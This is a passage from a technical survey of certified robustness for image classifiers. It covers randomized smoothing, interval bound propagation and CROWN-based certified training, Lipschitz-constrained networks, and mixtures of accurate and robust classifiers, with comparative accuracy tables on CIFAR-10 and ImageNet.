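For a fixed vote share, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise hides more of the image, so f makes more mistakes and the vote share falls. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate 110-layer network on noisy CIFAR-10 images for each noise level. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and certified to at least the given ℓ2 radius. At a radius of zero, this percentage is the clean accuracy.

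| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

Certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero because the number of noise samples limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 noisy copies of an input can certify a radius of at most about 0.95, however robust the classifier is.

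A large σ can also stop the smoothed classifier from ever predicting a class. If other classes surround the region that f assigns to one class, most noisy samples drawn around a point in that region fall outside it. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a 30-dimensional example in which the certified radius falls to zero even at the centre of the region once σ reaches 0.184.

### Denoising before the vote

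An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier and smoothed the combination. The proof still applies because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with an existing diffusion model. To match the noising formula given for DiffPure, they chose the time step at which

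σ² = (1 − α)/α

and multiplied the noisy image by √α. They then ran the diffusion model once, rather than through its usual sequence of steps, and classified the result. One step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image. The usual random sequence gives a sharper image with invented details, which may belong to a different class. A deterministic sequence did better than one step, raising a WideResNet's accuracy at σ = 1 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 evaluations of the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

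The gains were largest at small radii. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 71.1%, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier methods and 49% for Cohen and colleagues. At a radius of 3 it was 13.1%, below the earlier best of 23.4%. On CIFAR-10, with the classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, certified accuracy was 65.5% at 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0, compared with earlier bests of 63.4% and 39.8%.

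Some of the improvement came from better classifiers and more data. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection. A WideResNet-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, or 63.8% after fine-tuning, so most of the certified accuracy does not depend on the extra data.

The accuracy lost to smoothing is easy to measure here, because the same classifier can run with and without it. The vision transformer alone has 97.9% clean accuracy. With noise added to its input and the denoiser applied, its accuracy before fine-tuning is 88.1% at σ = 0.25, 77.0% at σ = 0.5 and 49.5% at σ = 1.

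### Adversarial training inside smoothing

Some of the best smoothed classifiers also use adversarial training. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) designed an attack on the smoothed classifier and trained the base classifier against it. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, this training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.0% to 57.6% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22.0% to 38.3% at 1.0. With extra training data, it reached 39.6% at 1.0, still ahead of the diffusion denoiser.

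Training on adversarial attacks may not be essential. A 2020 method that penalises disagreement between predictions on different noisy copies of an input reached certified accuracies of 58.1% at radius 0.5 and 37.8% at radius 1.0 without attacks. Both are within a percentage point of the results of adversarial training without extra data.

### Recent results

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level σ separately for each image instead of using a single σ for all images. They prove that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant within the certified radius. A second smoothed network chooses σ and certifies a radius within which that choice won't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

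The next table gives their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The fixed-σ rows use the diffusion denoiser without fine-tuning, and the last row includes fine-tuning.

| Noise level | Clean (%) | 0.5 (%) | 0.75 (%) | 1.25 (%) | 1.75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0.00 |
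| σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 |
| Chosen for each image | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 |

Choosing σ for each image gives one classifier with reasonable results at every radius. This helps much less if the budget is known in advance, because some fixed σ does better at every radius in the table except 1.75, even without fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.5 has higher certified accuracy than the adaptive one at every reported radius up to 1.5.

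The fixed-σ results are also lower than those Carlini and colleagues reported for a similar classifier. At a radius of 0.5, for example, the result is 57.02%, compared with their 63.0%. Using fewer noisy copies probably explains only part of the difference.

According to Sun and colleagues, the best known result at large radii comes from a network in an earlier paper, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), and is not the 8.83% at 1.75. The earlier paper also gives a reason to be careful about reported progress. Many studies rank methods by the average certified radius over all test images, which a trivial classifier can make arbitrarily large. Existing training methods had improved this average while making classifiers less robust on hard images.

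Other work improves the components. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses how denoising changes the images the classifier receives. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier and exploits the smoothness of its outputs to certify a larger radius.

### What the usual ℓ∞ budget requires

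Smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius. On CIFAR-10, the largest perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, so a certificate with at least that radius covers every allowed ℓ∞ perturbation. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the general rule that the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the image.

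The radius formula then gives the vote share required at each noise level. The third column shows how many noisy copies the procedure needs for a failure probability of 0.1% if the model classifies them all the same way. The last column repeats the clean accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' vision transformer before fine-tuning.

| σ | Share of copies that may disagree | Copies needed if all agree | Clean accuracy (%) |
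|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 in a trillion | 4 trillion | 88.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.025% | 27,300 | 77.0 |
| 1.0 | 4.1% | 165 | 49.5 |

When the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25, certification is impossible in practice. With σ = 0.5, the vote share must exceed about 99.97%, so at most ten of 100,000 noisy copies may get another label. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies is not enough, so nothing is certified at a radius of 1.75 with σ = 0.5 in the table of recent results. With σ = 1, a vote share of about 96% is enough, but σ then equals the whole range of a colour value and is about 32 times the largest change the attacker can make to it.

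At σ = 1, the classifier's accuracy on unmodified images is already far below the 73.71% that the leading adversarially trained network achieves under attack. Training specifically for large radii helps, but no method in Carlini and colleagues' 2022 comparison had a certified accuracy above 39.8% at a radius of 1.0. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so none could have exceeded 39.8% at 1.74.

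### How the number of pixels limits smoothing

Gaussian noise naturally suits ℓ2 perturbations. Three papers from 2020 showed that switching to another kind of noise can help only a little against ℓ∞ perturbations.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each colour value. For a fixed noise level and fixed vote shares, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of colour values in the image. When the vote is nearly unanimous, Gaussian noise gives a radius within a constant factor of the best possible for a broad family of noise distributions that includes Laplace and uniform noise.

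Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) asked how much noise is needed to certify a given ℓ∞ radius in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. To protect every possible base classifier, the noise on 99% of the colour values must have a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of colour values in the image. Since colour values have a fixed range, the noise eventually hides the image as d increases.

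*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the most general result. If a certificate uses only the label probabilities, and the noise still leaves different images distinguishable, the certified ℓ∞ radius cannot exceed a constant times 1/√d. The theorem covers every noise distribution, including ones that change from image to image.

Larger images require a larger ℓ2 radius to cover the same ℓ∞ budget. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so covering the usual budget of 4/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, even though the maximum change to each value is half as large as on CIFAR-10. With σ = 1, certifying that radius would require the classifier to give the same label to about 12 billion noisy copies of the image.

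*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) discusses a similar bound for ℓ2, which multiplies a factor of 5/√d by the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that length is about σ√d, so the √d cancels and the limit is roughly 5σ for images of any size.

These results limit what can be proved from a vote share about an arbitrary base classifier, so a particular smoothed network may resist much larger perturbations than its certificate covers. Larger images may also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that a photograph's content survives a higher σ at higher resolution, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. If the tolerable σ grew in proportion to √d, the certified ℓ∞ radius would stay the same as resolution increased.

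A certificate could also use more information about the network than the vote share. Yang, Duan and colleagues mention an existing algorithm that does this, but it is 100 times slower than those that use only the vote share. They also proved their theorem for two classes, so it might not apply to a certificate that uses the structure of many classes, though current certificates compare only the top two classes.

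Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the problem lies in the certificates rather than in smoothing. A certificate based on one vote share has to assume the worst-case flat boundary, so it understates robustness where the real boundary curves away from the attacker. Using uniform noise on CIFAR-10, they detected this underestimate for nearly half of the correctly classified images. They also proved that measuring vote shares under enough different noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the true robustness, with no loss of clean accuracy. However, the number of distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the input dimension d, so the result is only theoretical for now.

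Practical gains for ℓ∞ have been modest. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) uses part of the noise budget on a first pass over the image to choose what to mask before the final classification. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 points.

### Thousands of evaluations per image

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At 110 seconds each, the 50,000 ImageNet test images would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) uses this figure to argue for predicting the radius instead of sampling afresh for every image. Larger models have offset the gains from better hardware. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier processed 825 noisy copies per second, so 100,000 copies took about two minutes. With only 10,000 copies, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image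 for ordinary smoothing and 23 for their adaptive version.

Users who want only a label can take far fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image, labeled 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%. However, an attacker can cause more abstentions with a perturbation inside the certified radius. Such a perturbation cannot change the majority class, but it can make the vote too close for a small sample to show a clear winner.

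*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong and reducing that chance takes many more samples. The claim about samples is too strong. When all the votes agree, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the failure probability, so reducing that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the number. The computation that smoothing requires is a more serious obstacle than the small chance of a wrong certificate.

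### Comparing certificates with attacks

A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, apart from the small statistical error in the certificate. Certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds "regardless of the concrete attack algorithms" (*DiffSmooth*, 2023), while accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper estimate.

Certified and attacked accuracy show which of two classifiers is more robust only if one's certified accuracy is higher than the other's attacked accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned WideResNet-28-10 has 85.9% clean and 63.8% certified accuracy, while the adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 of Wang, Pang and colleagues has 95.16% clean accuracy and 83.68% under attack. The gap of about 20 points between the certified and attacked figures does not measure a difference in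 robustness, because the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 63.8% to 85.9%.

A classifier's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy. The smoothed network could therefore match the adversarially trained network's 83.68% only if the best possible attack lowered its accuracy by no more than 2.2 points, which is unlikely. The adversarially trained network is probably more robust at this budget, and it is certainly more accurate on clean images, by more than nine points. However, it was trained with synthetic images that the smoothed network's classifier lacked. The smoothed network's advantage is that no future attack can push its robust accuracy below about 63.8%, a guarantee the adversarially trained network lacks.

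## Training for provable bounds and limiting a network's sensitivity

Randomised smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies of each image because it treats the network as a black box. Certified training and Lipschitz-constrained networks instead use the network's weights to prove robustness, so they need no random sampling. Certified training computes how far an attacker could move the network's outputs and trains the network to keep that range small. Lipschitz-constrained networks use layers that cannot amplify a change to their input. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best of these networks have certified accuracies of 35% to 41% and misclassify almost half of ordinary images.

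### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains all the values an attacker could produce. If the attacker can change each colour value x by up to ε, the first interval is [x − ε, x + ε]. The calculation then goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Write each interval as a centre c and a radius r.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and biases b, compute the new centres as Wc + b and the new radii as |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
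3. At a ReLU layer, apply the ReLU to both ends of each interval.
4. At the output, compute the smallest possible lead of the correct class over every other class. If all these leads are positive, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.

The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary forward passes. To train with IBP, a developer applies the usual loss to the worst-case leads, which gives an upper bound on the loss under any attack. Adversarial training instead uses the loss under one particular attack, which may be lower than the worst-case loss.

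The bounds can be loose because IBP does not track how units depend on each other. Suppose a network has one input x, between −ε and ε, and two hidden units that both equal x. The output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. IBP gives each hidden unit the interval [−ε, ε] and the output the interval [−2ε, 2ε], because it allows one unit to be −ε while the other is ε. If the output layer also added ε, the true output would always be ε, but the interval would be [−ε, 3ε], so IBP could not prove that the output is positive.

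These errors can multiply from layer to layer. For example, a unit might have 100 incoming weights, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. If all its inputs rise by the same amount, its output does not change, but IBP gives the output an interval ten times as wide as each input's. Six such layers could make the interval a million times as wide.

Training can narrow the intervals by shrinking the weights or by avoiding features that cancel. In the two-unit example, setting both output weights to zero gives the same output with an exact bound. But in a real network, differences between related features can carry information, and a network that avoids them is less able to tell classes apart.

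In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed how closely a network adapts to the bounds used in training. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with IBP at 8/255. IBP then certified 26.7% of the test images, while CROWN, which usually gives much tighter bounds, certified only 17.3%.

### A nearly tight proof for an inaccurate network

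CROWN tracks the dependence that IBP leaves out. It bounds each unit by linear functions of the units before it and works back from the output to the input. In the two-unit example, it gives the exact answer, x − x = 0. The looseness in its bounds comes from ReLUs whose input could be positive or negative, which CROWN has to bound with one straight line above and another below.

Computing such bounds for every hidden unit can make training hundreds of times slower. Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the hidden layers and works backward only from the class scores. At 8/255, training starts with these tighter bounds and gradually switches to pure IBP.

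The provably robust network on RobustBench was trained with this method. It has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% certified accuracy. The certified figure is at most 0.4 points below the network's true robust accuracy, so the low accuracy must come from the network itself and how it was trained. Zhang and colleagues raised clean accuracy to 54.53% by keeping the ordinary loss at half weight until the end of training, but certified accuracy fell to 30.45%.

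Part of the low accuracy comes from the network's small size, so isolating the effect of training requires a comparison on the same architecture. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained the same seven-layer network in two ways for perturbations of up to 8/255. With adversarial training, it had 78.16% clean accuracy and 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. With training for certification, those figures were 55.13% and 36.80%, about 23 and 5 points lower.

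The adversarially trained network is more robust as far as anyone can measure, but nobody can prove it. With up to ten minutes of computation per image, De Palma's verifier certified 35.8% of the first 500 test images for the other network but none for the adversarially trained one.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure IBP trains against outputs that no attacker could produce. Most later methods reduce this excess by combining IBP with an attack. The simplest, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

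(1 − α) · L(attack) + α · L(IBP)

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval bound propagation (IBP). SABR instead finds an adversarial example and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it, within the full perturbation budget. TAPS splits the network in two and uses IBP for the first part and an attack for the second.

None of these losses is a true upper bound, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A slower verifier provides the proof after training. It splits the problem into cases according to whether particular ReLUs are on or off and bounds each case separately. The network only has to be simple enough for this verifier, which is a weaker requirement than being simple enough for IBP.

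The best recent methods also train the new network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network's internal features to resemble the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss above with a penalty for differences between the new network's class probabilities on the attacked image and the teacher's on the clean image.

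Melis and colleagues collected the following CIFAR-10 results. SortNet is a Lipschitz-constrained network, and the others are ordinary ReLU networks.

| Method | 2/255, clean (%) | 2/255, certified (%) | 8/255, clean (%) | 8/255, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| TAPS or its variant STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 49.96 | 35.25 |
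| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is nine points higher than IBP's, and its clean accuracy is almost twelve points higher. At 8/255, it gains five points of clean accuracy but only about half a point of certified accuracy. Even that half point is uncertain, because when De Palma trained CC-Dist six times at 8/255, its certified accuracy averaged 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way.

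Better verifiers would not help much at the larger budget of 8/255, where AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%, less than a point above its certified accuracy. At 2/255 the difference is 3.3 points. AD-CERT's teachers have 9.5 points more clean accuracy than it does at 2/255 and 19.9 points more at 8/255, so certified training loses roughly twice as much clean accuracy at the larger budget.

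The weight α controls this trade-off. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, Melis and colleagues found that lowering α raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first because the network became more accurate. It then collapsed when the verifier could no longer prove that the network's predictions were robust.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds often hurts in practice, which is surprising if loose bounds make networks inaccurate. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained small networks with five kinds of bound and certified each network with the bound used to train it. They measured tightness by how much each bound could certify on the same ordinary network.

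| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 (%) | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP without the change to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | – |

CROWN needed too much memory for the CIFAR-10 network. IBP, the loosest bound, gave the best result on both datasets.

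The comparison with hBox shows that the problem is in training. hBox keeps exact linear relations wherever a ReLU cannot change state and uses intervals elsewhere. It is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. With perfect optimisation, training with hBox could therefore never give lower certified accuracy than training with IBP, but gradient descent found worse weights with hBox.

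Jovanović and colleagues identified two likely reasons. One is that some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Consider a unit ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1. CROWN bounds the unit from below with the line 0 or the line x + w, whichever fits more closely over the unit's range. When w is just below zero, it uses 0, so the lower bound is 0. When w is just above zero, it uses x + w, whose minimum is about −1. The bound drops by 1 as w crosses zero, but the gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. The IBP lower bound stays at 0 throughout.

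Other bounds are continuous but depend on the weights in a complicated way. IBP's output bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights, while those of DeepZ and CROWN can be ratios of polynomials whose degree grows exponentially with depth, which makes gradient descent more likely to get stuck. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified bounds, but fixing one problem usually made another worse, and none of them beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss instead, so that gradient descent can train with the tight bounds.

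Zhang and colleagues had suggested a different cause: linear bounds restrict the network too much. As the training budget increased in their MNIST experiment, the weights stopped growing, and then shrank while the share of uncertified images rose. That pattern would also appear if gradient descent were stuck in a poor region where small weights were the easiest way to reduce the loss, so it does not rule out the optimisation account.

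It is less clear how far interval analysis limits what a network can represent. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This is compatible with the two-unit example, because another network can compute the same function without the cancellation. But the proof shows only that a suitable network exists, not that it has a practical size or that training can find it. De Palma cites newer work finding that networks can represent more under tighter bounds, and suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at 8/255.

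SortNet's result is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it. At 8/255, its certified accuracy of 40.39% is higher than AD-CERT's 36.69% accuracy under attack, so SortNet is more robust, and no stronger attack could change that. It is also slightly more accurate on clean images. At 2/255, though, it is far behind AD-CERT on both measures.

### Networks that cannot amplify a change

A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a classifier's constant is known, one ordinary forward pass is enough for a certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified ℓ2 radius as

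R = M / (L√2)

where M is the margin, the highest class score minus the next highest. The √2 appears because the most efficient attack raises one score and lowers the other by equal amounts. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, the difference between two of them changes by at most d√2. With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of about 0.14, or 36/255.

Randomised smoothing also limits a classifier's sensitivity, by adding noise to its inputs. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

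A large margin alone is weak evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network with a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but an attacker could eliminate that margin with a change of length about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

Every standard convolutional network has a Lipschitz constant, and multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound on it. For an ordinary network this bound is too large to be useful, since twenty layers that can each double a change give a bound of about a million. Designers therefore limit every layer's constant to 1, which for a linear layer means that no singular value of the weight matrix may exceed 1. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1, so that each linear layer preserves the length of every change.

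There are several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² is simple but keeps the matrix only approximately orthogonal. An exact method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses

W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

as the layer's weights, which are orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, this formula gives a rotation, and θ sets the angle. A third approach starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each training step.

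The LipNeXt network uses this third approach, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. *LipNeXt* proves that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. The network therefore replaces ordinary convolutions with shifts of some features to neighbouring positions and orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. A standard transformer would not work because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

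### What Lipschitz-constrained networks achieve

The next table gives the results for LipNeXt on CIFAR-10. The three right-hand columns show certified accuracy at different ℓ2 radii.

| Parameters and training images | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million, CIFAR-10 only | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million, CIFAR-10 only | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
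| 256 million, with synthetic images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million, with synthetic images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The largest LipNeXt network's clean accuracy is about two points below that of RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet. The best earlier network trained with synthetic images, BRONet from 2025, had 87.2% clean accuracy and 54.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. LipNeXt improved clean accuracy much more than certified accuracy at the largest radius.

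These radii are small. Even 108/255, or about 0.42, is less than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and about a quarter of the 1.74 needed to cover the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It covers every change of up to 1.95/255 per colour value, so it can be roughly compared with certified training at 2/255. LipNeXt has 92.7% clean and 55.8% certified accuracy, and AD-CERT has 79.2% and 65.1%. LipNeXt is much larger and learned from synthetic images, so the comparison does not show which method is better, but it does show that a certified network need not have low clean accuracy at small budgets.

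Smoothing still certifies more images at larger ℓ2 radii. For example, the fine-tuned WideResNet of Carlini and colleagues certifies 63.8% at a radius of 0.5. The difference is greater on ImageNet, where LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1. By 2022, a smoothed classifier had certified slightly more than that at a radius of 3.

A certificate's validity also depends on the program that computes it. A common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed program certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although it had many adversarial examples within that radius. They also warn that the low-precision arithmetic LipNeXt uses in training could invalidate its Lipschitz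 constant.

### Competing explanations for the lost accuracy

Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant to 1 need not make it less accurate, since dividing all the class scores by the network's constant leaves every prediction unchanged. But the division also shrinks the margins between scores, and keeping them large is difficult. Common training losses therefore penalize margins below a minimum, and the settings that raise certified accuracy at large radii tend to lower clean accuracy. For example, AOL, an older design, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255 without extra data, more than LipNeXt does, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

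One explanation for the lost accuracy is that constrained layers cannot represent good enough functions, which was a real problem for early designs. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, which shrinks some changes in its input, and later layers cannot restore them if no layer may amplify changes. Under this constraint, plain ReLU networks cannot even represent the absolute value function exactly. Activations that sort their inputs avoid the problem, as does LipNeXt's activation, which takes the absolute value of some units.

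Theory now gives less support to this explanation. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with sorting activations can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a 2025 proof extends this to ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues caution that these theorems cover only functions with a single output, whereas a classifier has one output per class. The proof for networks with sorting activations also uses ℓ∞ distances and may not carry over to ℓ2.

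*LipNeXt* places more weight on underfitting. Most earlier constrained networks had at most 32 million parameters and could not fit even CIFAR-100 well. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, so limited capacity was evidently lowering the smaller networks' accuracy.

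On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network mainly improved clean accuracy, while robustness at larger radii improved mainly with more data. Without synthetic images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. The larger network was overfitting, meaning its margins on the training images did not carry over to new ones. Adding synthetic images raised certified accuracy at that radius by 11.6 points. Doubling the network's size after that raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but certified accuracy at 108/255 by less than one point.

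Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, further progress would soon require enormous datasets. Synthetic images may also inflate the results if they resemble the test images, as they appear to do for adversarially trained networks.

On ImageNet, more parameters have not yet closed the gap. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised its clean accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 40.3% to 41.2%. An ordinary ResNet-50, with far fewer parameters, has 76.52% clean accuracy. The larger LipNeXt was trained without synthetic images, which had raised BRONet's clean and certified accuracy by three points each, so a lack of data may explain part of the remaining difference.

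## Combining a robust classifier with an accurate one

Certified training and Lipschitz limits require a single network to be both accurate and insensitive to small changes. Another approach combines the outputs of two networks, an ordinary one for accuracy and an adversarially trained one for robustness. The best mixtures have two to eleven points more clean accuracy than the adversarially trained network alone and one to four points less robust accuracy. However, they run both networks on every image, and almost all of their robustness comes from the adversarially trained one.

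### Mixing two sets of probabilities

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the class probabilities of the two networks:

mixture(x) = (1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

Here g(x) and h(x) are the class probabilities from the accurate and robust models, respectively, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The mixture predicts the class with the highest combined probability.

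Averaging the raw class scores would be riskier because scores have no upper limit. An attacker who pushed one of the accurate model's scores high enough could outweigh the robust model's scores. With averaged probabilities, the accurate model can add at most 1 − α to any class, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

This limit leads to a guarantee. Let y be the correct class and i any other class. On an attacked image, the lead of y over i in the mixture is

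(1 − α)(g_y − g_i) + α(h_y − h_i)

In the worst case, the attack makes the accurate model certain of class i, so g_y − g_i = −1. Suppose the robust model still prefers y by a margin of at least m under every perturbation within the budget. The mixture's lead is then at least αm − (1 − α), which is positive if

m > (1 − α)/α

The robust model's margin must exceed 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, when its weight α is 0.6, but only 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33, when α is 0.75. For example, suppose the robust model gives the correct class a probability of 0.75 and the runner-up 0.15, a margin of 0.60, while the attacked accurate model gives the runner-up a probability of 1. At α = 0.6, the correct class gets 0.45 and the runner-up gets 0.09 + 0.40 = 0.49, so the attack succeeds. At α = 0.75, the correct class wins by 0.56 to 0.36.

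The required margin reaches 1 at α = 0.5, so the robust model must be completely certain. Below 0.5, the required margin exceeds 1, which is impossible. For example, at α = 0.4, even a robust model that is certain of the right answer adds only 0.4 to the correct class, while the accurate model can add 0.6 to a wrong one. Using a weaker condition would require some knowledge of how the accurate model behaves under attack.

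The guarantee depends on the robust model's own robustness. If that model's probabilities have a known Lipschitz constant, the mixture also has a certified radius, which is proportional to the amount by which the robust model's margin on the unmodified image exceeds (1 − α)/α. An image with a margin of 0.9 keeps about 63% of the robust model's certified radius at α = 0.75, but only 26% at α = 0.6. For an adversarially trained model, nobody can prove the margin on perturbed images. Researchers estimate it with attacks, so the mixture's robustness is no more certain than the robust model's.

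### Why robust models' mistakes are easy to overrule

Mixing raises accuracy because robust models tend to be confident when they are right and hesitant when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues measured the average gap between the two highest class probabilities for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design:

| Predictions | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, clean images | 0.982 | 0.854 |
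| Wrong, clean images | 0.698 | 0.434 |
| Correct, under AutoAttack | – | 0.774 |
| Wrong, under AutoAttack | 0.986 | 0.553 |

The contrast is clearer in the medians. The robust network's median gap is 0.933 on attacked images it classifies correctly and 0.378 on clean images it misclassifies.

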